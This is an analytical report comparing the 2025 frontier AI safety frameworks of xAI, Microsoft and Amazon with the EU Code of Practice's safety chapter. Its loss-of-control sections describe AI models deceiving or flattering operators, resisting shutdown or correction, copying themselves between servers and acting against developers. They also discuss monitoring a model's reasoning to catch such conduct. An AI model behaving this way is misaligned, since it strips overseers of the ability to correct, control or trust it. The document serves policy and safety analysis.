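# How the 2025 safety frameworks of xAI, Microsoft and Amazon compared with the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice

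## What were the Seoul frameworks, and what does the EU Code ask for?

A frontier AI safety framework is a published document that explains how an AI developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. xAI, Microsoft and Amazon each promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025. xAI, which develops the Grok models and which some sources from late 2026 call SpaceXAI, published a draft that same month and a final version in August.

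In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that covers many of the same topics in more detail. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, and xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed the part on severe risks. Comparing their 2025 frameworks with that part shows how much of what the EU now expects they had already committed to voluntarily.

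### The promise made in Seoul

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them at the start: Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, IBM, Cohere, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the later total at 20. Each of these Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

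In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; full text archived by AGORA), companies agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model across its lifecycle, including before deployment. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A company could define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it could be checked whether the model had crossed it. Companies also had to describe what they would do when a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks back below the threshold.

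The other paragraphs cover accountability and openness. Companies committed to assign roles and sufficient resources, to tell the public how they were carrying out the work, and to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society.

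The Seoul commitments are voluntary. The text names no body to check the frameworks and no penalty for a company that publishes a thin one or none. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a recurring survey by the AI evaluations nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies with a published framework. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, are not on the list.

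### The three documents

At 14 pages, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is the longest. Its change log dates the first version to 8 February 2025. Microsoft traces the document to the Seoul commitments and gives its purpose as managing potential risks to national security and to public safety at scale. The company tracks three capabilities:

- significant help to someone who wants to develop and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
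- significant help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks
- "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks, including AI research, without a human in charge of each step

Microsoft deliberately keeps its framework's scope narrow. It screens models that its teams are optimising for frontier capabilities, other models it expects to have them, and any model whose pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its general AI governance programme covers everything else.

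Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, has eight pages, and the last three are an appendix on the company's existing security practices. Amazon presents the document as consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul commitments and thanks METR for feedback. The framework's central promise is not to deploy a model that exceeds specified thresholds without appropriate safeguards. It sets one threshold each for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research and development. The framework applies only to frontier models that Amazon itself develops, and a separate responsible-AI programme covers their less severe risks.

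The final version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) is nine pages long and dated 20 August 2025. It concentrates on malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, it looks especially at requests that could lead to more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covers transparency, outside review and information security. xAI says that it "may utilize" the thresholds, metrics and procedures it describes, which is looser than Amazon's promise not to deploy. The framework mentions neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU Code of Practice, although the code had been published almost six weeks earlier.

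People who follow the industry often rank these three companies below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly because of their models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025. Their statement opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the rules. Microsoft notes that it optimises many of its models for speed and efficiency rather than for advanced capabilities. The three companies' frameworks were also newer. The March edition of METR's survey (2025) linked to version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework at a time when Microsoft's was at version 1. A lower ranking does not exempt a company from EU law, because the duties depend on the individual model.

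### From the AI Act to the Code

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It contains rules for the providers of general-purpose AI models, which are the companies that develop models able to perform many kinds of task and put them on the market. It also contains additional rules for models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, an annotated copy of Article 55, includes the legal definition of systemic risk. Such a risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale across the value chain. It also has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

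Article 55 sets the duties for providers of these models. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists four. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave); assess and mitigate possible systemic risks; monitor, report and address serious incidents; and maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity.

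These broad duties leave companies much discretion over what counts as enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is meant to reduce that discretion. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds, with feedback from providers and civil society. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for providers of all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter (the Code, for short) is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

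Providers do not have to sign the Code. Under Article 55(2), as reproduced in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* (consolidated text of July 2026), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The European Commission says on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories can expect less administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way.

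Signatories do not get immunity. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the obligations that the standard covers. The Code carries less weight. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could carry out every measure in the Code and still, in principle, fall short of Article 55. Nor is a company necessarily in breach of the law if its framework lacks something in the Code, since it may have met the duty in some other way.

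The Code is still the best available standard for comparing the frameworks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, and thought it might also shape expectations outside Europe.

### The ten commitments

A company that signs the Code (a signatory) takes on ten commitments, each with more detailed "measures" beneath it. Several of them involve the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* has the official summaries, which come down to this:

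1. Framework: write a state-of-the-art framework, apply it, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office of it.
2. Risk identification: identify the systemic risks that a model poses and develop scenarios for each.
3. Risk analysis: study each risk through model evaluations, risk modelling, estimates and monitoring after release.
4. Risk acceptance: set criteria for acceptable risk and decide by them whether to go ahead with a model.
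5. Safety mitigations: build in safeguards that keep the risks acceptable throughout the model's life.
6. Security mitigations: protect the model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
7. Model Reports: report to the AI Office on a model's risks and safeguards before the model goes on the market.
8. Responsibility: decide who answers for systemic risk, give them adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture.
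9. Serious incidents: track and document them, and report them to the authorities without undue delay.
10. Documentation: keep records of all this and publish summaries of the framework and Model Reports where necessary.

Commitments 2 to 6 work as a loop. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats all three steps. Every signatory must cover four risks, which the Code calls "specified systemic risks": CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

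The decision in the middle of the loop depends on acceptance criteria, which a company uses to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. These criteria are normally risk tiers, measurable levels of risk defined by, for instance, what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a signatory must also leave a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment, capabilities that emerge later and safeguards that people get around. Some of the evidence is to come from independent external evaluators, who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

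The Seoul commitments cover most of the same loop, including thresholds, safeguards and a possible decision not to proceed. The regulator's role is newer. Seoul signatories agreed to share unpublished details with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, as appropriate, whereas signatories of the Code must give the AI Office an unredacted framework, Model Reports and reports of serious incidents.

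### Which models count

A model falls under the systemic-risk duties if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it is at least as capable as the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the AI Act uses the amount of computation as a stand-in. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, another law firm's guide, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities once a model's cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. The AI Office treats a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose from 10^23 operations, a hundredth of that amount. Because the 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption, a provider above it can argue that its model does not belong in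 the systemic-risk category.

In the statement that names o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Code's drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under these duties. They warn that the threshold may soon fail to single out the most advanced models, because estimates put hundreds of models above it within a few years, and they urge the Commission to update the threshold.

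Microsoft's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's, and it counts only pre-training, while the Act counts cumulative computation. A Microsoft model could therefore be legally presumed to pose systemic risk without automatically falling under Microsoft's framework, though the company might still screen it because of its expected capabilities.

### Who signed, and from when the duties apply

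The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters of the code of practice, including Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the AI Act's obligations on transparency and copyright. Counting xAI, nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories appear on the Commission's page. Meta, which has published a framework, is not listed.

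The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models that were already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). The EU has since postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It kept 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

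Since that day the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, pointed out that these powers reach any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing a request for information.

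The European Commission's official online text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to any company with a turnover above EUR 500 million, and for a turnover of EUR 100 billion it is EUR 3 billion. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider the provider's commitments under a code of practice when setting the amount.

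Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, before the duties applied and five months before the final Code appeared. xAI published its final version 18 days after the duties took effect and nearly a year before the Commission could enforce them.

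## How can one tell from a public document whether an obligation was met?

None of the three frameworks follows the order of the Code's ten commitments, so a reader comparing them has to take each obligation in turn and look for a matching promise. If a framework doesn't address a subject, the reader also has to know whether the Code requires the framework to cover it.

### Where the Code puts its demands

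Some demands concern the contents of the framework itself. Measure 1.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, lists them. A framework must explain and justify the company's acceptance criteria, outline the safeguards needed at each risk tier, and estimate when the company will have a model above the highest tier that its models have reached so far. It must also set out:

- the points in a model's life at which the company runs lighter tests
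- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model
- who is responsible for systemic risk
- how the company updates the framework

Beyond these items, a "high-level description" of the company's processes is enough, and it may cover planned processes as well as existing ones.

Much of the information belongs in the Model Report, where the company must justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable, give its evaluation results, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company has to publish at most a summary, from which it can remove sensitive commercial information.

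Other obligations require actions that a company could take without mentioning them in its framework. For example, it must normally give independent external evaluators free access to a model after release, and keep technical documentation for at least ten years.

Microsoft's framework of February 2025 sets thresholds for three capabilities, but harmful manipulation is not among them. The Code requires the framework to include risk tiers for harmful manipulation, so the document has a gap regardless of what tests Microsoft was running under its wider AI governance programme. The framework also contains no random samples from evaluations, but this is not a gap because those belong in the Model Report. Microsoft added a threshold for harmful manipulation in its 2026 version, which closed the gap in the document but does not show when the company began testing for the risk.

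It is less clear how much the "high-level description" has to cover. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, distinguishes passages that Measure 1.1 requires from passages that it does not. METR takes the description to cover Commitments 2 to 6, from risk identification to security. The Code's glossary supports a wider reading, because it counts Commitments 7 to 10 as "governance mitigations" and includes these among the mitigations that a framework must describe. A framework could therefore leave out incident reporting on METR's reading, but would have to describe it at least briefly on the wider one. The wider reading fits the text better, but a few sentences would satisfy it, so omitting reporting or record-keeping is a smaller fault than omitting risk tiers.

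It also matters which version of the Code an older comparison uses, because the same commitment number can refer to different obligations in different versions. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final text has ten. METR based an earlier version of its template on the March draft.

### From wording to verdict

Three verdicts are enough for the comparison:

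- Met: the framework contains a specific commitment that satisfies the measure.
- Partly met: the framework contains a commitment, but it is vaguer or narrower than the measure, or optional.
- Not met: the framework contains no such commitment.

All three verdicts apply only to the document. A company may still have acted on an obligation marked "not met". Microsoft and Amazon also could not have broken the Code in February 2025, because it was not yet final.

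The choice between "met" and "partly met" often depends on a word or two. Microsoft promises that it "will pause" development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Carrying on despite such a risk would break that promise, so a promise like this can count as met. Its commitment on outside testers is weaker, because evaluations involve qualified external experts "as appropriate". Microsoft decides when that is, so it could evaluate its models without any outsiders and still say that it had followed its framework.

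xAI introduces its thresholds and procedures with "may utilize", which is even weaker, because a company cannot break a promise that it may do something. The passage still has some value because it shows that xAI has considered the problem and has a method in mind. But where the Code uses "will", a framework that uses "may" or "as appropriate" meets the measure only in part.

Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The wording is firm, but the promise's value depends on which safeguards Amazon would consider appropriate, and a company's own document usually leaves that decision to the company. The Code also uses "appropriate" often, but its glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which gives the AI Office a standard to apply.

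Some of the Code's measures are themselves conditional. For instance, a signatory has to arrange external assurance of its risk management only "as appropriate", so a framework with the same condition would not fall short on that point. A reader therefore has to compare a framework's wording with the wording of each measure.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (through safeguards, security and monitoring), and governance. A framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion, and it earned less for writing "we may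 consider" than for writing "we will". They scored only the frameworks, and ignored model cards, research papers and all other material. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the highest-scoring company's practice on each criterion would score 54%, a "peer ceiling" three times the median.

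| | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI | Median of the twelve | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 16% | 18% | 54% |
| Identification | 7% | 11% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 13% | 16% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 28% | 23% | 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 25% | 21% | 16% | 20% | 75% |

The three companies have almost the same total score, but their scores in individual areas differ. xAI scored above the median for identifying and analysing risks, but had the lowest score of all twelve companies for treating them. Microsoft and Amazon scored below the median in the first two areas and above it in the other two. A company's total score therefore doesn't reliably show how well it did on any single obligation.

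The two-point gap between xAI and the others also means little. Adjacent marks on the scale for each criterion are up to 25 points apart, and the paper acknowledges that reasonable evaluators might disagree about which to give. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one by 25 points would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, so about five such changes would close the gap.

xAI also replaced its draft with the final version while the study was under way, and the authors rescored it. They found that "would" in the February draft had become "may" in several places, which cost xAI marks. The earlier version was not very firm either: xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) presented its thresholds and procedures as ones that "could be used".

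A score of 18% measures a company against SaferAI's own criteria, not against the Code. Those criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and SaferAI describes them as an aspirational benchmark. It notes that they resemble some of the Code's provisions but leaves an exact mapping to future work. Some of the criteria are stricter than the Code. For example, SaferAI looks for a limit on acceptable risk that combines the probability of harm with its severity, which no company had, while the Code lets a company define its risk tiers by what a model can do. The Code goes further in other areas, above all in what companies must give the regulator.

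*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares five frameworks, including Microsoft's, with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000, but does not score them. The frameworks often left basic matters implicit, including what counts as a risk, why the company chose its thresholds, and how test results translate into the likelihood and severity of harm.

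This agrees with SaferAI's results, but the two studies are not fully independent. Three of the memo's authors work at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the scoring study. The memo also criticizes the standards. They are often abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. The general standards do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, whereas some of the frameworks, including Microsoft's, provide channels for it. Comparing the frameworks with standards from other industries can therefore miss things that the frameworks do well.

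### Do the documents understate what companies do?

A company with a low score could reply that it does more than it publishes. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its submission to a reporting scheme run by the OECD, gives this some support. In it, Microsoft explains that its Responsible AI Standard and other policies contain the detailed requirements for evaluating models and reducing their risks. Someone who reads only Microsoft's 14-page safety framework sees a small part of these requirements.

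Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong internal practices and little documentation would score too low, and point out that a company can also score too high. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a published summary of a model's tests and limitations), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A possible defence is that only the draft framework existed at the time, and xAI expected it to apply to models not yet in development in February. That defence does not apply to another promise in the draft, to release an updated version within three months. The final version came out about six months after the draft.

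Evidence from the wider industry also gives little reason to assume that companies' practice is better than their documents. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They had done most on measures such as watermarking and least on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The update also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations in the reporting scheme that Microsoft used, which found that few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

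Some obligations cannot be met by an internal policy. Measure 1.1 requires the framework itself to contain certain things, including risk tiers, so setting out the tiers in an internal policy would not be enough. Other obligations require a company to do something, such as protect a model against theft. A company could do this without describing it publicly, so one cannot tell from a public document whether the obligation was met. The AI Office can investigate, however, and signatories must keep track of their processes and key decisions so that they can show them to the Office on request.

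### Is the science too young for firmer promises?

Companies can also argue that nobody yet knows how to do some of this well. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because understanding of how to assess frontier risks is still "nascent and evolving". Bengio and colleagues agree that the field is at an early stage, and say it lacks clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable, linking a model's capabilities to that level, and choosing safeguards to match.

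SaferAI's results offer a test of the argument that immature science is the main obstacle. If it were, even the best provisions would score badly, especially where the methods are newest. That is roughly what happened in analysis and evaluation, where the peer ceiling is only 39%. In governance, however, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could appoint them without a scientific breakthrough. Immature science is a poor excuse for failing to say who is responsible for a decision, even if it reasonably excuses an imprecise threshold.

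The 54% ceiling calls for some caution, because no company has all of these provisions and they might not work well together. Sixteen of the 65 highest marks went to companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capabilities. The researchers suggest that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

The ceiling is not a legal standard either. The Code defines best practice as what providers of the most capable models accept as best, and a provision that only one company has adopted may not qualify. Still, if one company has published a firm commitment, another cannot easily claim that writing one is impossible.

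Some of the missing content is value judgement rather than science. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request, OpenAI counted the refusal as success at the task, assuming the model could have done it. This risks overestimating the model's abilities in order to avoid missing a real danger. Better tests might reduce the uncertainty, but somebody still has to decide which mistake would be worse. Martino Lena argues that the Code leaves companies too much freedom in how they justify such decisions, and she wants the AI Office to list the points at which they must explain them.

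## Did the frameworks cover the risks the Code names?

All three frameworks covered CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. None covered harmful manipulation, and only xAI's treated loss of control as a separate risk. Commitment 2 of the Code also calls for companies to look for risks beyond a fixed list, but the three frameworks contained very little about this.

### How Commitment 2 works

In Measure 2.1, Samwald and colleagues set out a procedure for identifying systemic risks:

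1. The company compiles a list of risks that its model could pose and that might be systemic. It works from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature and the sources of each risk.
3. It decides on that basis which risks are systemic.
4. It adds the four specified systemic risks, whatever the first three steps turned up.

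Measure 2.2 then requires the company to develop scenarios for every risk it has identified.

Under the Code, a company starts with a wide list of possible risks, such as major accidents, harm to public mental health, discrimination, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The company also has to consider general research, incidents involving its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office.

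The company then narrows the list to risks that fit the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The case for keeping a risk is stronger if the harm is hard to reverse or a few people could trigger it. A company has to consider non-consensual intimate images, and it can drop that risk only after examining it. It might do so, for instance, if it concludes that much weaker models can already produce such images, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

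The Code sorts the sources of risk into three groups. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as automate AI research. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceive people or resist changes to its goals. The third group is the model's circumstances, including the tools it can use and how many users it has.

The company has no discretion over the four specified risks, which the Code defines as follows:

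- CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making them much easier for malicious actors
- loss of control: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

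### The three lists compared

| | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Met | Met | Met |
| Cyber offence | Met | Met | Met |
| Loss of control | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| Harmful manipulation | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Search for other risks | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Scenarios for each risk | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

All three companies named both CBRN and cyber offence as risks. Their CBRN passages cover people who want to build or use a weapon, but not the accidents that the Code also mentions. This gap is small, because the Code's explanation of the risk is also mostly about malicious actors.

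xAI concluded that its models did not substantially increase the risk of nuclear or radiological misuse. It was reasonably confident that they had not trained on secret nuclear information, and it expected strict controls on nuclear material to make anything they produced unusable. This still counts as identifying the risk. The Code allows a company to find a specified risk acceptable, as long as it has analysed it first.

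Harmful manipulation is the clearest omission. xAI came closest to covering it by measuring whether its models deceive or flatter their users, but it treated these as signs of possible loss of control. A model that is honest with its user could still write propaganda tailored to individual voters if the user asked for it. The gap matters especially for xAI because the public can use its Grok model on the social network X. Under the Code, a risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with a model's reach.

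Microsoft and Amazon have the better excuse for omitting manipulation, as they published their frameworks before the Code was final, when such frameworks did not usually list it. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body in which both companies take part, published its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The report described an emerging consensus that frameworks should include CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, but it did not name manipulation.

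Microsoft may also have left out manipulation because it assigned "more culturally contextual risks", which depend heavily on how and where people use a model, to its wider AI governance programme. It did not name manipulation as one of these risks, but the description fits. The same persuasive text might be harmless in a marketing tool and dangerous in a network of fake accounts, and a test of the model alone would not distinguish the two.

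The Code instead calls on companies to consider a model's likely uses and surroundings when they assess it, so they can't leave out a risk because it depends on context. They can't leave out the four specified risks for any reason.

Stelling and colleagues gave all three companies 0% for explaining why they had excluded risks. Other companies had tried to explain their exclusions. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which compared five companies' frameworks with the Code's measures, notes that Anthropic consulted experts on persuasion and decided that the capability was not yet understood well enough to include. That explanation would not satisfy the Code either, but outsiders can dispute it.

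### Is "advanced autonomy" the same as loss of control?

Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" refers to how much expert work a model can complete alone. At the high level, a model can do several days' worth of general work and recover from complex errors. At the critical level, it can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

Tracking autonomy can reasonably be said to cover loss of control. A model that needs human help every few hours is unlikely to evade its operators for long, so a company that tracks autonomy should get some warning before losing control becomes a realistic danger. The Code supports this connection. It lists the capabilities to operate autonomously and to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and says that loss of control may emerge from models "autonomously creating or improving" other models.

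However, a model can be highly autonomous and still obedient, and Microsoft's thresholds do not cover a model's propensity to deceive its operators or resist correction. Microsoft would rate a model critical if it could run an entire AI research programme, even if it always stopped when told to. A weaker model that resisted being shut down might get only a medium rating.

Microsoft's safeguards also mostly address misuse, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse and releasing models first to trusted users. One exception is the automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning that Microsoft uses "as appropriate", which could reveal a model working against its operators.

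Microsoft's framework covered loss of control only partially, because tracking autonomy is most useful while models are weak. Stelling and colleagues distinguish several ways to argue that a model is safe: it lacks dangerous capabilities, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A low autonomy rating supports only the first argument. Once a model reaches the high level, Microsoft needs one of the others, and its framework provided little basis for making them about loss of control.

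Amazon's threshold is further from the Code's definition. It describes a model that replaces human researchers and fully automates the development of frontier models. Amazon's concern is that such a model could speed up work on models that pose greater CBRN, cyber or "other severe risks". Amazon defines all its critical capabilities as ones that could cause significant harm "if misused", so its account covers harm from what people do with the technology but not from a model that acts against its developers' wishes.

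Amazon's central promise also concerns public deployment, but a model that automates research could escape control inside the company before its release. Amazon's coverage still counts as partial, though only just, because the company tracks a capability that the Code explicitly links to loss of control.

xAI approached the problem from the other side. It looked for loss of control mainly in a model's propensities, particularly deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). It also acknowledged that AI systems might develop values that conflict with humanity's interests. Deception is on the Code's list of things from which loss of control may emerge, but sycophancy is not. A flattering model may be a poor source of information about its own faults, yet its operators can still switch it off.

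xAI did consider one relevant capability. It pointed out that many loss-of-control scenarios assume a model with strong hacking skills, which it would need to copy itself between servers or prevent a shutdown, and that xAI already tracked these skills as part of malicious use. It did not treat automated AI research as a separate risk. The nearest it came was a plan to assess how much of the company's code its models wrote, as something it might publish.

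xAI is rated "met" because Measure 2.1 only requires a company to identify loss of control as a risk, and xAI's framework did so by name. But its coverage of the risk was about as incomplete as Microsoft's. Microsoft tracked whether a model could act on its own, and xAI tracked whether a model showed signs of being untrustworthy. The Code treats both as sources of risk, and a company would need to track both to judge how likely it was to lose control of a model.

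### Did the companies look for risks not on their lists?

The four specified risks are a minimum. To satisfy the rest of Measure 2.1, a framework should also describe, at least briefly, how the company looks for other risks.

Microsoft said it chose the risks in its framework by assessing the severity and likelihood of a range of possible risks from new capabilities, then including the highest-priority ones. Internal and external experts advised it on the list, which it promised to revisit "frequently". But it did not explain where the candidate risks came from or how severe and likely a risk had to be to make the list. Microsoft also set no deadline for revisiting the list, and the first published change came a year later.

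Microsoft also puts its frontier models through its wider governance programme, which might cover much of what the Code lists under fundamental rights and society. Under the Code, companies are also meant to consider whether the capabilities of the most advanced models have made any of these harms systemic, and Microsoft's framework does not show that anyone in the programme does this. A company could manage discrimination well in each of its products without ever checking whether the underlying model has made it systemic. It is also unclear whether anyone checks for this in Amazon's separate responsible-AI programme, which has eight "dimensions".

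In its framework, Amazon promised to work with governments, experts and other companies so that its thresholds took account of "evolving (and potentially new) threats". It also promised to keep building a network of internal and external red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and expected them to give early insights into emerging critical capabilities. In its submission to the OECD's Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, Amazon said it identifies emerging risks through benchmarks, expert red-teaming and risk assessments involving people. These methods can reveal unexpected risks, but Amazon did not describe how it would add such a risk to its list.

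xAI offered the least. It monitored the public's conversations with Grok on X and said that this sped up its identification of risks. The Code does count monitoring after release as a source of information. But xAI said it was watching for risks of the kind its framework already covered. Elsewhere in the same document, it observed that most people use AI in private, which limits how much outsiders can report. The same problem limits what xAI can learn from public posts, since somebody planning an attack is unlikely to ask for help in one.

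SaferAI's scores for risk identification show the same weakness. The area as a whole breaks down like this:

| | Share of area score | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of known risks | 20% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Reasons for leaving risks out | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Search for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Risk modelling | 40% | 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Risk identification overall | | 7% | 11% | 22% |

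SaferAI gave Amazon 10% for unknown risks, the highest score of the twelve companies, and gave nine others, including Microsoft and xAI, zero. Its criterion is stricter than Measure 2.1. SaferAI wanted a dedicated search before release, with details of the team's expertise, time and access to the model, and a better score also required outsiders to carry out such a search. Measure 2.1 requires a structured process but does not prescribe these details. Microsoft's outline therefore deserves some credit under the Code, although SaferAI gave it none.

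SaferAI scored Amazon too low on known risks. Its explanation lists nuclear and radiological risks among those Amazon left out, but Amazon's CBRN threshold explicitly includes them. If SaferAI raised that score by one step, from 25% to 50%, Amazon's score for identification would rise from 11% to about 16%, the median. Amazon would still get no points for explaining its exclusions, and its framework does not mention manipulation.

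### Are xAI's five steps a scenario?

xAI's lead in the table comes largely from one passage, on biological and chemical weapons. It names five critical steps at which xAI restricts its models from giving detailed information or substantial help:

- planning an attack
- getting around controls on the supply of materials and equipment
- acquiring or producing dangerous agents
- understanding what makes a pathogen spread or cause disease
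- carrying out the laboratory work

xAI worked these out with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation RAND and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. Stelling and colleagues called the passage the industry's leading practice. They gave xAI 50% for publishing risk models and 50% for having outsiders validate them. With their weights, these two marks account for 30 of xAI's 31 percentage points in risk modelling. The remaining criterion was the method for building such models, on which xAI scored 2%.

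The Future of Life Institute was more critical, noting that xAI never combined the steps into specific scenarios. The criticism is fair, because xAI can use the steps to decide where to put its filters, but they do not describe an attack. SaferAI's own glossary defines a threat scenario as specifying who the attacker is, which capabilities they need, how the attack proceeds and what harm results. xAI's list covers how the attack proceeds in some detail but includes little about the attacker.

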